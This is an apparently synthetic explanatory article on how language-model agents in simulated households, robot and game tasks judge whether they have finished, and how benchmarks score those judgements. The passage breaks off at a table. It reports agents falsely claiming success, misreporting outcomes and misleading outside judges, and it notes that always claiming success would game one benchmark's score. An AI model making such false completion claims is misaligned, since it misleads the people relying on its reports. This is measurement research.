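# Can language models reliably judge their own task completion in embodied and game environments?

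## What it means for a model to judge its own task, and how the judgement is checked

A language model can control a robot in a simulated house, a robot arm at a workbench or a character in a video game. Software gives the model an instruction and a picture or description of the surroundings, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out. Researchers call the model and software together an agent. In many of these settings, the agent gets no signal when the task is complete, so it has to decide when it has finished and stop.

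That decision can go wrong in opposite directions. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is told to turn on a lamp, turns it on, and keeps walking through the house because it has not recognised that the task is over. In another of the paper's tests, models had to walk up to a refrigerator and open it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the door and then reported success. Other models ended the task with reports that contradicted the state of the refrigerator, some of them after failing to open it. A results table that records only "task failed" would not distinguish these models' errors from the lamp agent's.

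### The agent loop

*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in a form that fits most such systems. The agent receives an instruction *u*, which describes the environment and the goal. At step *t*, it has a history *e*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁) of its past actions *a* and the observations *o* that followed them. The language model chooses the next action *a*ₜ from *u* and *e*ₜ. The environment then changes and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. An episode is one attempt at one task, with a limit on the number of steps.

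Whether the lamp is on is a fact about the environment's state, but the agent receives only observations, which show part of that state. Because of this partial observability, every judgement about completion is an inference from the history. The observations can contain little information. Chen and colleagues give the agent one first-person colour image per step, up to 20 turns of its own text as memory, and no message about whether an action worked. In the household tasks of *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the text returned after each command states only that the command has finished, even when the robot's control layer rejected it, so the agent has to work out from the images whether anything happened. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because the low-level controllers of real robots rarely report why an action failed.

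A model can also misjudge its progress when it has the information it needs. In one episode in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to find and eat bread and then lie down. The simulator made it drop the bread. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, although its hunger reading had not changed and the bread lay in plain view on the floor. In another episode, the agent ate an eggplant, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and reported its progress with 96% confidence.

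### Finished, stuck or impossible

An agent may have to judge that it has finished its task, that it is stuck, or that the task is impossible. Each judgement requires different evidence, and researchers need a different way to check each one.

"Finished" is the easiest judgement to check, because a simulator can test whether the goal holds at that moment. "Stuck" depends on what would have happened if the agent had carried on, which no single state reveals, so researchers look for visible symptoms. Wei and colleagues looked for the same command repeated at least three times in a row, and found this in about a third of failed episodes. Checking "impossible" requires tasks that the designers know to be unsolvable, and most benchmarks deliberately leave these out. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program with full access to the simulator had completed, so an agent that declares one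 of them impossible is always wrong.

Some experiments combine the judgement that a task is complete with other reasons to stop. Lu and colleagues, who study early exit (ending an episode before the step limit), ask the model whether it should stop. The stricter version of their question lists four grounds for a YES: the agent is repeating itself, it keeps checking its options without progress, its recent thoughts suggest that the task is complete, or the task is no longer achievable. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but a YES may mean that the task is done or that it is hopeless, so it can't be scored as a claim of success.

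### Who does the judging

In the most direct arrangement, the acting model judges its task during its own turn, by choosing an action that ends the episode. This action is the word EXIT in Lu and colleagues' work and a stop command in Wei and colleagues'. In the robot-arm tasks of *CodeActionBench*, by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), it is a command named "done", with which the model also reports, yes or no, whether it succeeded.

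The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and limits, can also request the completion judgement in a separate call. In a variant of their experiment, Lu and colleagues send the history to the same model after every action and ask only for YES or NO. In this call, the model doesn't have to choose its next action, and it reads its earlier thoughts as part of that history.

Both arrangements are self-assessment in the strict sense, because the same model performs the task and judges the result. A model that counted an eggplant as bread while acting may make the same mistake when it judges.

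When another model judges a recording of an attempt, its verdict measures how much of the outcome a model can tell from the images when it has nothing else to do, not whether the acting model knew what it had done. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gave thirteen models the instruction and the record of each finished robot attempt, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. Such verdicts also matter in their own right, because developers use them to reward models in training, filter training data and trigger another try. They are only loosely comparable to self-assessment, because the outside judge may see the whole attempt at once but cannot move closer for a better look.

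*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that evaluation is structurally biased when the same model acts and grades. It draws on earlier research in which language models preferred text similar to their own, and preferred it more strongly the better they recognised it. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of models that evaluate agents, found mixed results. Of three models that judged both their own runs and those of others, one was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on its own, one was about equally accurate on both, and one was 15.7 points less accurate on its own. Most of the gap seems to come from differences in how hard the runs were to judge. Averaged over 25 evaluators, accuracy was 74.9% on the first model's runs and 65.1% on the third's. There is reason to suspect self-evaluation, but a comparison cannot show whether models judge their own runs less accurately unless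 it accounts for how hard each run is to judge.

An outside judge can also be misled if it reads the agent's text. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation, although its booking had failed. The judge may then repeat the agent's claim of success.

### Four outcomes and two measures

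Checking an agent's claim that it completed a task requires ground truth, meaning evidence of the outcome that doesn't depend on the claim. Simulators can provide this from their internal state, but most commercial games don't give access to theirs. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays games from text instructions, therefore used three sources: the environment's state where it was accessible, programs that check the game screen and the agent's key presses, and human raters who watched video.

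Comparing the agent's claim with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes. This table shows counts for a hypothetical agent that succeeds in 60 of 200 episodes.

| | Goal reached | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | True claim: 57 | False success: 56 |
| Agent does not claim success | Missed completion: 3 | No false claim: 84 |
| Total | 60 | 140 |

The cell with 84 episodes can include both episodes where the agent states that it failed and episodes where it reaches the step limit without stating anything. Lyu and colleagues count silent endings separately because a forced ending leaves the agent's final judgement unknown.

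Real runs fall into all four cells. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed walking directions in 50 episodes, where success meant ending within 3 metres of the goal. The system accepted a stop in 21 episodes, and 18 of those stops were right. The three wrong ones were 3.04, 3.37 and 4.07 metres from the goal. The other 29 episodes ran out of actions, eight of them within 3 metres of the goal. In one of those eight, the agent was 0.68 metres away and its last decision was to move forward. The harness also checked each stop before accepting it, so these figures describe the whole system and not the model's judgement alone.

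The invented agent claims success in 95% of its successes and 40% of its failures. It is right in 57 + 84 = 141 of 200 episodes, or 70.5%, but plain accuracy is a poor guide because an agent that never claimed success would be right in 140. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. The invented agent scores the mean of 95% and 60%, or 0.775, while the agent that never claims success scores 0.50, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues use balanced accuracy because their sources contain successes and failures in different proportions. Their best model scored 0.77.

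Someone who receives a success claim also needs to know what share of the agent's success claims are true. For the invented agent, that share is 57 out of 113, or about half.

This share depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how well it judges. If *s* is the success rate, *t* the rate of success claims among successes and *f* the rate among failures, then

share of success claims that are true = *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

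If *t* stays at 95% and *f* at 40% while the agent improves to 140 successes in 200 episodes, it makes 133 true claims and 24 false ones, so 85% of its claims are true. If it instead gets worse and succeeds in only 20, it makes 19 true claims and 72 false ones, so 21% are true. Balanced accuracy is 0.775 in both cases. A weak agent's claims are less likely to be true even when its judgement is no worse, because it has more failures to mistake for successes. So a new model whose claims are true more often may only have become better at the tasks.

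Low success rates also make it hard to measure how accurately true successes are judged. The weakest system that Lyu and colleagues tested succeeded in two of 75 attempts (2.7%), which is too few for a meaningful estimate.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does, since it gives false successes and missed completions equal weight. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* treats a false success as much the worse error when the verdict decides whether to release an agent, because a wrongly rejected attempt leads only to a retry or a discarded sample. A missed completion may also do harm if the agent keeps acting after it has reached the goal, since later actions can undo the result.

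### Why many benchmarks cannot show these errors

Some environments end the episode as soon as the goal is met, so the agent never has to recognise that it has succeeded. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written on behalf of a working group of navigation researchers, objects to this practice, arguing that an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". It recommends requiring a special action, DONE, and counting an episode without it as a failure however close the agent came. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) keeps the requirement for agents that search for objects, and describes the stop action as a sign that the agent "believes" it has arrived.

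Requiring an agent to stop tests whether it recognises that the task is complete, but the usual score counts both stopping in the wrong place and reaching the goal without stopping as task failures. Chen and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and found that none scores the agent's judgement separately. In six, only the evaluator ends the episode. In the other four, the agent has a stop action, but whether it stops correctly is scored only as part of task success.

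The choice of rule can change a reported success rate considerably. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in the navigation test was 52%, counting as successes the eight episodes that ended at the goal without a stop. Under the rule of Anderson and colleagues, which counts those episodes as failures, it would be 36%.

Navigation researchers have long had a partial way to measure how well an agent judges when to stop. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) gives each agent a second success rate, computed as if the agent had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large gap between this kind of "oracle" rate and the ordinary one indicates difficulty in knowing when to stop. But the gap misses an important kind of false success. An agent that never comes near the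 goal and confidently stops in the wrong room fails under both measures, so its error does not widen the gap.

Wei and colleagues sorted the failures by how each episode ended. When the ten models acted directly, 30% to 55% of failed episodes, depending on the model, ended because the model stopped too early, and the rest ran out of actions. Stopping every episode as soon as the goal was first met would have raised the models' success rates by up to 9.0 to 11.7 percentage points, because in some failed episodes the agent reached the right state but did not end in it.

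When an agent has no stop action, evaluators have to infer its judgement from its behaviour. *SIMA 2* measured whether the agent stood still, as a sign that it recognised completion, but an agent may also stand still because it doesn't know what to do next. An explicit claim of completion avoids this ambiguity if evaluators keep it separate from the task result. Chen and colleagues do this by scoring a final report separately from the state of the simulated house, and Lyu and colleagues by using a hidden verifier whose verdict the agent never receives.

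## Text environments where the agent may stop early

Lu and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP, November 2025) added a stop action to five text environments that had none. They mainly wanted to save computing time, because an agent that has gone wrong often repeats useless actions until it reaches the step limit. They concluded that early exit removed many of these useless actions "with only minor drops in agent performance".

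The study's four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so its scores are out of date, but its method still matters. The harm from stopping at the wrong moment is hard to measure, and in these environments an agent that stops because it believes it has finished is always wrong.

### The tasks

The tasks come from five environments in *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language-model agents. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks. BabyAI has 112 tasks in which the agent finds and moves objects on a 20-by-20 grid. ScienceWorld has 90 simulated experiments, such as measuring the melting point of orange juice. The other two environments are games. One has 20 text adventures from the Jericho collection. The other, PDDL, has 60 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or mixing cocktails, and is named after the language that defines them.

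In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. It starts with a list of the furniture in the room and types commands such as "open fridge 1". After each command, the environment returns a sentence describing the result. Ma and colleagues divide this task into four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that has completed only the first subgoal has made 25% progress.

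For a task with *K* subgoals, the progress rate at step *t* is the largest share of them that the agent has met in any state so far:

*r*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ),

where *f* is 1 if state *s*ᵢ meets subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, a program looks for telltale sentences such as "You pick up the pencil 1", and the last subgoal is the environment's own success signal. The PDDL puzzles use the share of goal conditions that hold. To test the measure, four of the benchmark's creators rated the progress of 60 recorded attempts per task type without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the scores was above 0.95 for every type.

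Lu and colleagues limited each episode to 40 steps. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and two Mistral models, which they label 7B and 24B. The models wrote a short thought before each action.

### Two ways to stop

The first method adds a sentence to the agent's prompt that allows the EXIT action. The second does not change the prompt and relies on the separate YES/NO check after every step. A combined version requires both. The check runs first, and if the answer is YES, the exit instruction lets the agent confirm the decision.

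Like the strict form of the check, the stricter exit instruction applies both when the environment "appears complete" and when further progress is unlikely. Llama3.1-70B received this instruction but a milder wording of the check. The results show only whether and when the model exited, so when an exit prevents a success, we can't tell whether the model thought it had finished or gave up too soon.

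### Measuring wasted steps and lost progress

Lu and colleagues introduce a measure for the benefit of early exit and another for its cost. Redundancy steps are the steps that an agent takes after it last meets a new subgoal:

RS = *n*(total) − *n*(last new subgoal).

RS is zero if the agent completes the task, and equals the whole length of the episode if it meets no subgoal. Progress degradation is the progress that an agent loses compared with a reference run without early exit:

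PD = max(PR(reference) − PR(exit), 0).

Suppose an agent with the egg task opens the fridge at step 4, takes the egg at step 5, cleans it at step 11 and exits at step 16. It has met three of four subgoals, so its progress is 75%, and it has taken 16 − 11 = 5 redundant steps. If the reference run goes on to find the microwave at step 21, it reaches 100%, so exiting early lowered progress by 25 percentage points. If the reference run instead wanders until step 40 without finding the microwave, it ends at 75% with 29 redundant steps, so exiting early avoided 24 steps without lowering progress.

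Exiting at step 16 is a mistake in one case and a good decision in the other, but in both, the five steps before it count as redundant, even if the agent spent them looking for the microwave. Redundancy therefore tends to fall when episodes get shorter, whether or not the agent judged its situation correctly.

### What Llama3.1-70B lost

Llama3.1-70B was the strongest of the four models. Its results appear below, with percentages also converted to task counts to give totals across the five environments.

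| | No exit | Exit instruction | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success | 76.1% | 61.2% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| BabyAI success | 49.1% | 36.6% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| ScienceWorld success | 34.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| PDDL success | 45.0% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Jericho success | 35.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tasks solved, of 416 | 222 | 170 | 196 | 205 |
| Average steps per task | 26.1 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 21.5 |

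The instruction lost twice as many tasks as the separate check and saved fewer steps. This may be because the model had to choose its next action and decide whether to stop in the same reply, but the wording of the two prompts also differed.

Lu and colleagues call the loss minor, citing mainly progress rates. They state that the separate check lowered Llama3.1-70B's progress by less than 2, 3 and 4 percentage points in ALFWorld, BabyAI and ScienceWorld, though their results show a slightly larger drop of 3.5 points in BabyAI. Success rates fell further, by 5.9, 7.1 and 6.6 points, because an agent that stops just before the last subgoal keeps most of its progress but fails the task. Across all five environments, the check cut steps by 39% and solved tasks by 12%. The instruction cut solved tasks by almost a quarter, and neither loss is minor for someone who needs the tasks done.

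Progress degradation makes the loss look larger than the average progress rate does. With the check, average progress on ALFWorld fell 1.8 points, from 81.1% to 79.3%, but degradation was 8.7 points. The two figures are consistent if degradation is an average over tasks that counts every gain as zero. In that case, losses on some tasks would have lowered average progress by 8.7 points and gains on others would have raised it by 6.9, for a net loss of 1.8.

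The gains are odd because stopping an attempt cannot add progress to it, and the separate check did not change the prompt from which the model chose its actions. They are most likely due to chance. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness in their choice of words, and one different action near the start can change the whole episode.

Chance should produce losses as readily as gains, so comparing two runs without early exit would probably show a degradation of about 7 points or more. Lu and colleagues do not report such a comparison, which would have shown how much of the 8.7 points was due to stopping. Much of it is probably noise. The net drop of 1.8 points is a better estimate of the effect on progress, although it is uncertain too.

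### How much could be chance

Repeated runs of the same agent can differ a great deal. When Ma and colleagues repeated their tests, GPT-4's success rate on ALFWorld was 46.3%, with an interval of plus or minus 20.3 points, even with the temperature set to zero. The intervals for open models were much narrower, but those models almost never succeeded at ALFWorld, so their success rates had little room to vary. Their intervals are therefore a poor guide to how much results vary for a model that solves three quarters of the tasks.

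Lu and colleagues report one figure per setting, without confidence intervals. If each ALFWorld result is treated as an independent sample of 134 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of roughly 5 points. This estimate is probably somewhat too large, since every setting used the same tasks. By this estimate, the 14.9-point drop with the instruction is hard to attribute to chance. The 5.9-point drop with the check could be chance if ALFWorld were the only evidence, but success also fell in the other four environments.

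The combined version gained 4.5 points on ALFWorld, which is only six tasks and well within chance variation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the changed prompt may have led to more varied behaviour. That is possible, but the same combination lowered Llama3.1-70B's success in each of the other environments, so there is little reason to expect the gain to recur.

### Environments that end the episode at success

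These results are limited evidence about completion judgements because, in ALFWorld at least, the agent does not have to recognise its own success. Ma and colleagues note that ALFWorld emits a success signal when the agent achieves the goal. The source code of TextWorld, the game engine under ALFWorld, marks a game as done once the player has won or lost. According to the TextWorld documentation, later commands then normally have no effect.

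The step counts confirm that episodes ended when the agent succeeded. Without an exit option, Llama3.1-70B averaged 19.0 steps per ALFWorld task, out of a limit of 40. An agent that had to keep going after success would have averaged 40. If the model's 32 failures all ran to the limit, its 102 successes took about 12 steps each. Consistent with this, Mistral-7B solved none of the PDDL puzzles without an exit option and averaged exactly 40 steps.

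The episode ended as soon as the agent succeeded, so an agent that could still choose EXIT had not reached the goal. Every exit it made because the task seemed complete was therefore a false success, and missed completions could not occur. An exit it made because it was stuck could be right or wrong, depending on what would have happened if it had continued. The study can show some of the harm from stopping too soon, but not whether the models recognised success when they reached it.

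One result indirectly suggests that false successes were common. The two smaller models received a milder exit instruction, in which the only stated reason to exit is believing that the task is complete. With this instruction, Llama3.1-8B solved 19 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and averaged 15.9 steps. At that average, no more than 53 episodes can have run to the step limit, so at least 62 of the failed episodes must have ended in an exit. If the model followed the instruction literally, it wrongly judged each of those tasks complete. But it may also have used EXIT to give up, although the instruction did not mention giving up.

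Missed completions do appear elsewhere in *AgentBoard*, in tasks where the agent has to end the episode itself. Ma and colleagues observed that CodeLlama-34B, a model from 2023, often failed to produce the "finish" action in tasks with software tools. On questions that required database lookups, it made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13B (60.0% against 52.5%) but succeeded about half as often (13.3% against 25.0%).

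### Handing over to a stronger model

Stopping early is more useful if something else can then take over. To test this, Lu and colleagues had Mistral-24B start each ALFWorld task and ran the separate check after every step. When the check returned YES, Llama3.1-70B took over with whatever remained of the 40-step limit. They report that this raised the success rate by over 10% from the 58.2% that Mistral-24B achieved alone with the same limit.

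Their breakdown of individual tasks suggests a smaller benefit. Llama3.1-70B completed about 15 tasks after a handover. Without early exit, Mistral-24B had failed seven of these and solved the other eight or so. It had also solved two tasks that were lost with early exit, because it exited and Llama3.1-70B did not finish them. The net gain is therefore five tasks, or 3.7 percentage points.

The two accounts are consistent if the run with early exit also solved, before any handover, about nine tasks that the run without it had failed. The total gain would then be about 14 tasks, or just over 10 points. But neither an exit nor a handover can explain those nine successes, so they would again be chance differences between runs, and the handover itself would account for well under half of the reported gain.

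The breakdown also provides rare evidence of wrong decisions to stop. Mistral-24B exited about ten tasks that it had solved when it had no exit option. Some of those exits may have been reasonable, if the attempt with the exit option had gone worse than the one without it. But in about eight of the ten cases, the stronger model could still finish the task within the remaining steps.

An improvement of just over 10 points would bring the pair to about 69%, still below the 76.1% that Llama3.1-70B achieved alone, so the handover makes sense only when the stronger model costs much more to run. The test also doesn't show that Mistral-24B chose good moments to ask for help, because it doesn't include a comparison with handovers at a fixed step. Even a badly timed handover would probably help, because the stronger model is so much better at these tasks.

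### Successors in 2026

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, also stop agents early to save computing time, but without asking the model for its own assessment. After each of the first six rounds, a simple statistical classifier uses the model's internal activations (the numbers computed while producing its action) to estimate how likely the episode is to fail. If the estimate is above a threshold, the episode ends. The thresholds are set using earlier episodes with known outcomes, and the user chooses what share of the successful ones must pass every check.

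Ruan and colleagues work from recordings of complete episodes, so they can compare each proposed stop with what happened later in the same episode. This avoids the noise in progress degradation, because a stop that would have cut off a success is an error that variation between runs cannot explain. They have not yet measured the effect of stopping live agents and using the saved computation for something else.

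They also point out that small errors accumulate when a system checks repeatedly. If two checks each pass 98% of successful episodes, together they may pass only 96%. The same arithmetic applies to asking a YES/NO question after every step. A success that takes 12 steps involves 11 checks before the last action. If each check wrongly returned YES 2% of the time, independently, the agent would stop early and lose about a fifth of such successes.

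On ALFWorld, which Ruan and colleagues chose as a hard case, the method saved 10.7% of the text generated by Qwen-2.5-7B while letting 94.3% of successful episodes finish. It saved only 1% to 4% for a weaker model, because there were too few successes to set the thresholds with confidence, and in that case the method doesn't stop episodes early. In the crafting game TextCraft, it saved up to 60.2% with a target of letting 90% of successful episodes finish. The classifier needs only modest accuracy to produce these savings. On ALFWorld with Qwen-2.5-7B, it ranked a random failed episode as more likely to fail than a random successful one about 81% of the time.

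Classifiers that used only outward signs, such as error messages and the probability of the model's chosen words, were barely better than chance after the first round. The activations therefore contain information about failure that the agent's visible behaviour does not yet show. The model may not be able to report this information if asked, and some of it may reflect how hard the task is rather than anything that has already gone wrong.

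Where software can read the state of the environment, it can check for completion without asking the model at every step. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for household tasks, uses a language model once, at the start of the episode, to translate the instruction into conditions on the state. A program then tests those conditions as the system searches for a plan. *TESS* avoids asking the model at each step because of the cost and because the model may misjudge completion, especially when the state description is long and the instruction complex. A wrong translation would still make the program stop at the wrong point, but the model can't wrongly declare success partway through the episode.

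*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) applies a similar division to agents that use software tools. The agent may propose to stop but must submit evidence, and a fixed program compares that evidence with the task's requirements and a record of what the tools returned.

Both approaches need a goal that a program can test, which much everyday agent software lacks. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run ends when the model produces text of the required type and calls no tools. Google's framework provides a "finish task" tool. MetaGPT runs an agent until it "thinks it is time to stop" or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

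## A household simulator that scores the final report separately from the task

In VIGIL, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, the agent decides when to end the episode, whereas ALFWorld ends it once the task succeeds. The agent must end each episode with a report on the outcome, and a program then compares that report with the hidden state of the simulated house.

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models on the same 1,000 episodes. Two models that reached the goal about equally often differed by almost 20 percentage points in how often they also reported it correctly. VIGIL is therefore good at exposing missed completions. Its main score is much less useful for detecting false successes, because an agent that fails a task gets zero whether it admits the failure or claims success. Readers can work out how often the success claims were true from the paper's more detailed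 counts.

### The tasks and the final report

The episodes take place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and include houses from a companion program, ProcTHOR. The agent can move, turn, look up or down, act on an object by giving a point in the current image, or report. Chen and colleagues did not tell the agent whether its actions worked, because an agent given that information could produce a correct report just by repeating it.

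A language model drafted the tasks, the simulator checked that each one could be completed, and a person reviewed a sample. The benchmark has eight families of 125 episodes each.

| Family | What the agent has to do before it reports | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Click on a named object that is in view | 5 |
| Distance approach | Move to within 1.5 metres of a visible object | 12 |
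| View search | Find an object that is out of view | 20 |
| State verification | See whether an object is open or closed, or on or off | 5 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and open it, close it, switch it or pick it up | 25 |
| Search and interact | Do the same with an object that is out of view | 35 |
| Sequential manipulation | Carry out several steps in order, such as opening a container and taking something out | 30 |
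| Constraint resolving | Deal with an obstacle, then act on the object | 40 |

The first four families each test a single skill in a short episode, and the last four combine those skills.

A report consists of a short reason and one of eight status words: success, fail, unsafe, invalid, on, off, open or closed. In state verification, the correct answer is one of the last four. In the other families, it is "success" if the agent has reached the goal and normally "fail" if it has not. An episode ends without a report if the agent reaches the step limit or takes too many invalid actions.

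The prompt warns the agent not to report success "from visual plausibility alone". When Chen and colleagues removed this warning, the open models' overall scores changed by less than five points.

### How the scoring works

Each episode receives two scores, which depend on *s*, the state of the house when the episode ends:

*W* = 1 if *s* meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1 and the agent ended the episode with a report that matches *s*, and 0 otherwise.

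Chen and colleagues call the first score world completion and the second benchmark success. They average each score over all episodes to get the percentages *W* and *B*. *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

The matching rule for every family except state verification is:

match = (status is "success" and *W* = 1) or (status is "fail", "unsafe" or "invalid" and *W* = 0).

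In state verification, the agent has nothing to achieve, so *W* = 1 means the object's state can be observed at the end. The report has to give exactly the right word.

Suppose the task is to open a refrigerator. An agent that opens it and reports success scores 1 on both *W* and *B*. An agent that opens it and then wanders until the step limit scores 1 on *W* and 0 on *B*. An agent that fails to open it scores 0 on both, whatever it reports. Under the second half of the matching rule, a report of "fail" is correct in this last case, but *B* is still 0 because it also requires *W* = 1.

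Chen and colleagues label the failures to separate these cases. A "false report" is any report that does not match the state of the house. "No report" means that the agent reached the step limit without reporting. A third label covers episodes that ended because of invalid actions. If the agent correctly reports that it failed, the episode gets none of these labels.

Because *W* depends on the final state, the gap can miss failures to stop. If an agent comes within 1.5 metres of a chair, does not report, and walks away, *W* is 0 and the episode looks like a failure to reach the chair. View search is an exception because its goal stays met once the object has come into view.

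### Equal success at the task, unequal reports

The clearest contrast is between Doubao-Seed-1.8, a closed model from ByteDance, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open model with 38 billion parameters. Doubao reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL in 39.9%, but on *B* Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL 17.4%.

InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it correctly in 225 of them. It made no report in 201 of those episodes and a wrong one in the other 24. Doubao reached the goal in 404 episodes and failed to report it correctly in only 33.

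The difference is largest in pixel grounding, where the agent only has to click on an object and report. InternVL clicked on the right object in 99 of 125 episodes but correctly reported success in 20. Doubao clicked correctly in 96 and reported success in 94. Task difficulty can hardly explain this difference, although InternVL may have misunderstood the reporting procedure rather than the state of the task.

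*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents, cites the 19.7-point difference in *B* as evidence that the fault lies in agents' self-reports and not in any particular set of tools. It wrongly attributes part of the difference to agents that reported completion without achieving it. Such an episode scores zero on both measures, so it cannot widen the gap between them. The difference between Doubao and InternVL comes almost entirely from missed completions.

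However, Doubao claimed success in 353 episodes that it had failed, compared with 49 for InternVL. Although Doubao is much better at reporting its real successes, someone who acts on every success claim would be misled by it far more often.

In the longer tasks, most models have small gaps because they rarely reach the goal. InternVL reached it in only 1.6% of constraint-resolving episodes, so its gap there could not exceed 1.6 points even if it never reported. Chen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the short tasks and on approach-and-interact to study reporting.

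### Agents that report too readily and agents that stay silent

Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. By contrast, three open models often reached the step limit without reporting: InternVL3.5-38B in 66.1% of episodes, Qwen3-VL-32B in 44.6%, and MiMo-Embodied-7B in 43.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4 made a report in 94.0% of the episodes in which it had reached the goal and in 91.7% of those in which it had not, so its decision to report was almost unrelated to the outcome. InternVL reported much more often when it had reached the goal (49.6%) than when it had not (14.1%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, also reported more often when it had reached the goal (99.3%) than when it had not (57.4%).

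Claude Sonnet 4 nevertheless has a gap of only 4.1 points, close to Doubao's 3.3. Its gap is small because it reached the goal in just 252 episodes and reported nearly all of those. The gap does not include its 650 false successes. An agent that claimed success at the end of every episode would have no gap outside state verification. Chen and colleagues recognise this and warn against using the gap alone as a measure of reliability.

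They also calculated what each model would have scored if it had taken the same actions but always given "success" as its final report. This lowered *B* for eight of the ten models they analysed in detail. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 21.1% to 16.0% and GPT-5.4 from 24.7% to 17.6%. Chen and colleagues interpret these two drops as confirmation that the two models' problem is wrong reports, not missing ones.

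The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. "Success" is never an accepted answer in state verification, so a policy of always reporting success scores zero there. In the other seven families, it earns a point whenever the agent has reached the goal, which is the most any reporting policy can earn. Its score for each of the ten models is therefore the number of goals reached outside state verification. With this policy, GPT-5.4 would have scored on 176 episodes instead of 157 in those seven families, but lost all 90 of its correct answers in state verification.

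In seven of the eight families, the best way for an agent to raise its *B* score without getting better at the tasks is to claim success every time. A developer who wants to train an agent on *B* would need to add a penalty for falsely claiming success or some credit for admitting failure.

The agents rarely admitted failure. Subtracting the correct and false reports from all reports leaves the episodes in which the agent failed and gave a negative status, presumably "fail" in most cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a negative status in 6 of its 423 failed episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 13 of 748. GPT-5.4 did so in 108 of 708, or 15%, a far higher share than the others.

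### Why GPT-5.4 has so many false reports

GPT-5.4 made 540 false reports, but only 302 of them were false successes. The state verification family can account for at most 35 of the other 238, because GPT-5.4 answered the remaining 90 episodes in that family correctly.

GPT-5.4 made a report in 607 of its 708 failed episodes. In 302 it claimed success, and in 108 it gave one of the negative answers that the matching rule accepts after a failure. At most nine of the remaining 197 reports came from state verification, so at least 188 came from tasks where the agent should have answered "success" or "fail".

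The scoring program treats any unrecognized word as "invalid", which would count as a correct report after a failure. Therefore, only the words "on", "off", "open" and "closed" could have made these 188 reports false. GPT-5.4 seems to have often described an object's state when it should have stated whether the task had succeeded. This is an inference from the totals, since Chen and colleagues do not give a breakdown by word.

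The same habit would explain why GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 13 approach-and-interact episodes but received credit for only one. If it opened a refrigerator and reported "open", it described the refrigerator correctly but still failed on *B*. The prompt may have contributed, since its instruction to report the observed state in "state-recognition tasks" is easy to misapply to a task that involves opening something.

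The 54.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.4 made an untrue statement. If the model fails to open a refrigerator and reports it as "closed", the report is true, but the program counts it as false. Reporting it as "open" would amount to a false claim of success, even if it wasn't labeled as one. Claude Sonnet 4's false-report rate is much easier to interpret, because 650 of its 699 false reports were plain claims of success.

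### What share of the success claims were true

Outside state verification, an agent gets a point on *B* only if it reached the goal and reported "success". Dividing the number of points by the number of success claims therefore gives the share of those claims that were true.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on *B* in 564 episodes, 113 of them in state verification. Excluding those 113 leaves 451 true claims, against 225 false successes, so about 67% of its claims were true. GPT-5.4 made 157 true claims (247 − 90) and 302 false ones, so 34% were true. Claude Sonnet 4 made 154 true claims (211 − 57) and 650 false ones, so 19% were true.

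These estimates assume that no false successes came from state verification, but the assumption makes little difference. Even if each model had wrongly answered "success" in every state-verification episode it failed, the shares for the other families would rise only to 68%, 37% and 21%.

The table below shows the same calculation for the ten models, using the 875 episodes outside state verification. It also gives balanced accuracy, counting silence after a failure as correct.

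| Model | Goals reached | True success claims | False successes | Share of claims true | Balanced accuracy |
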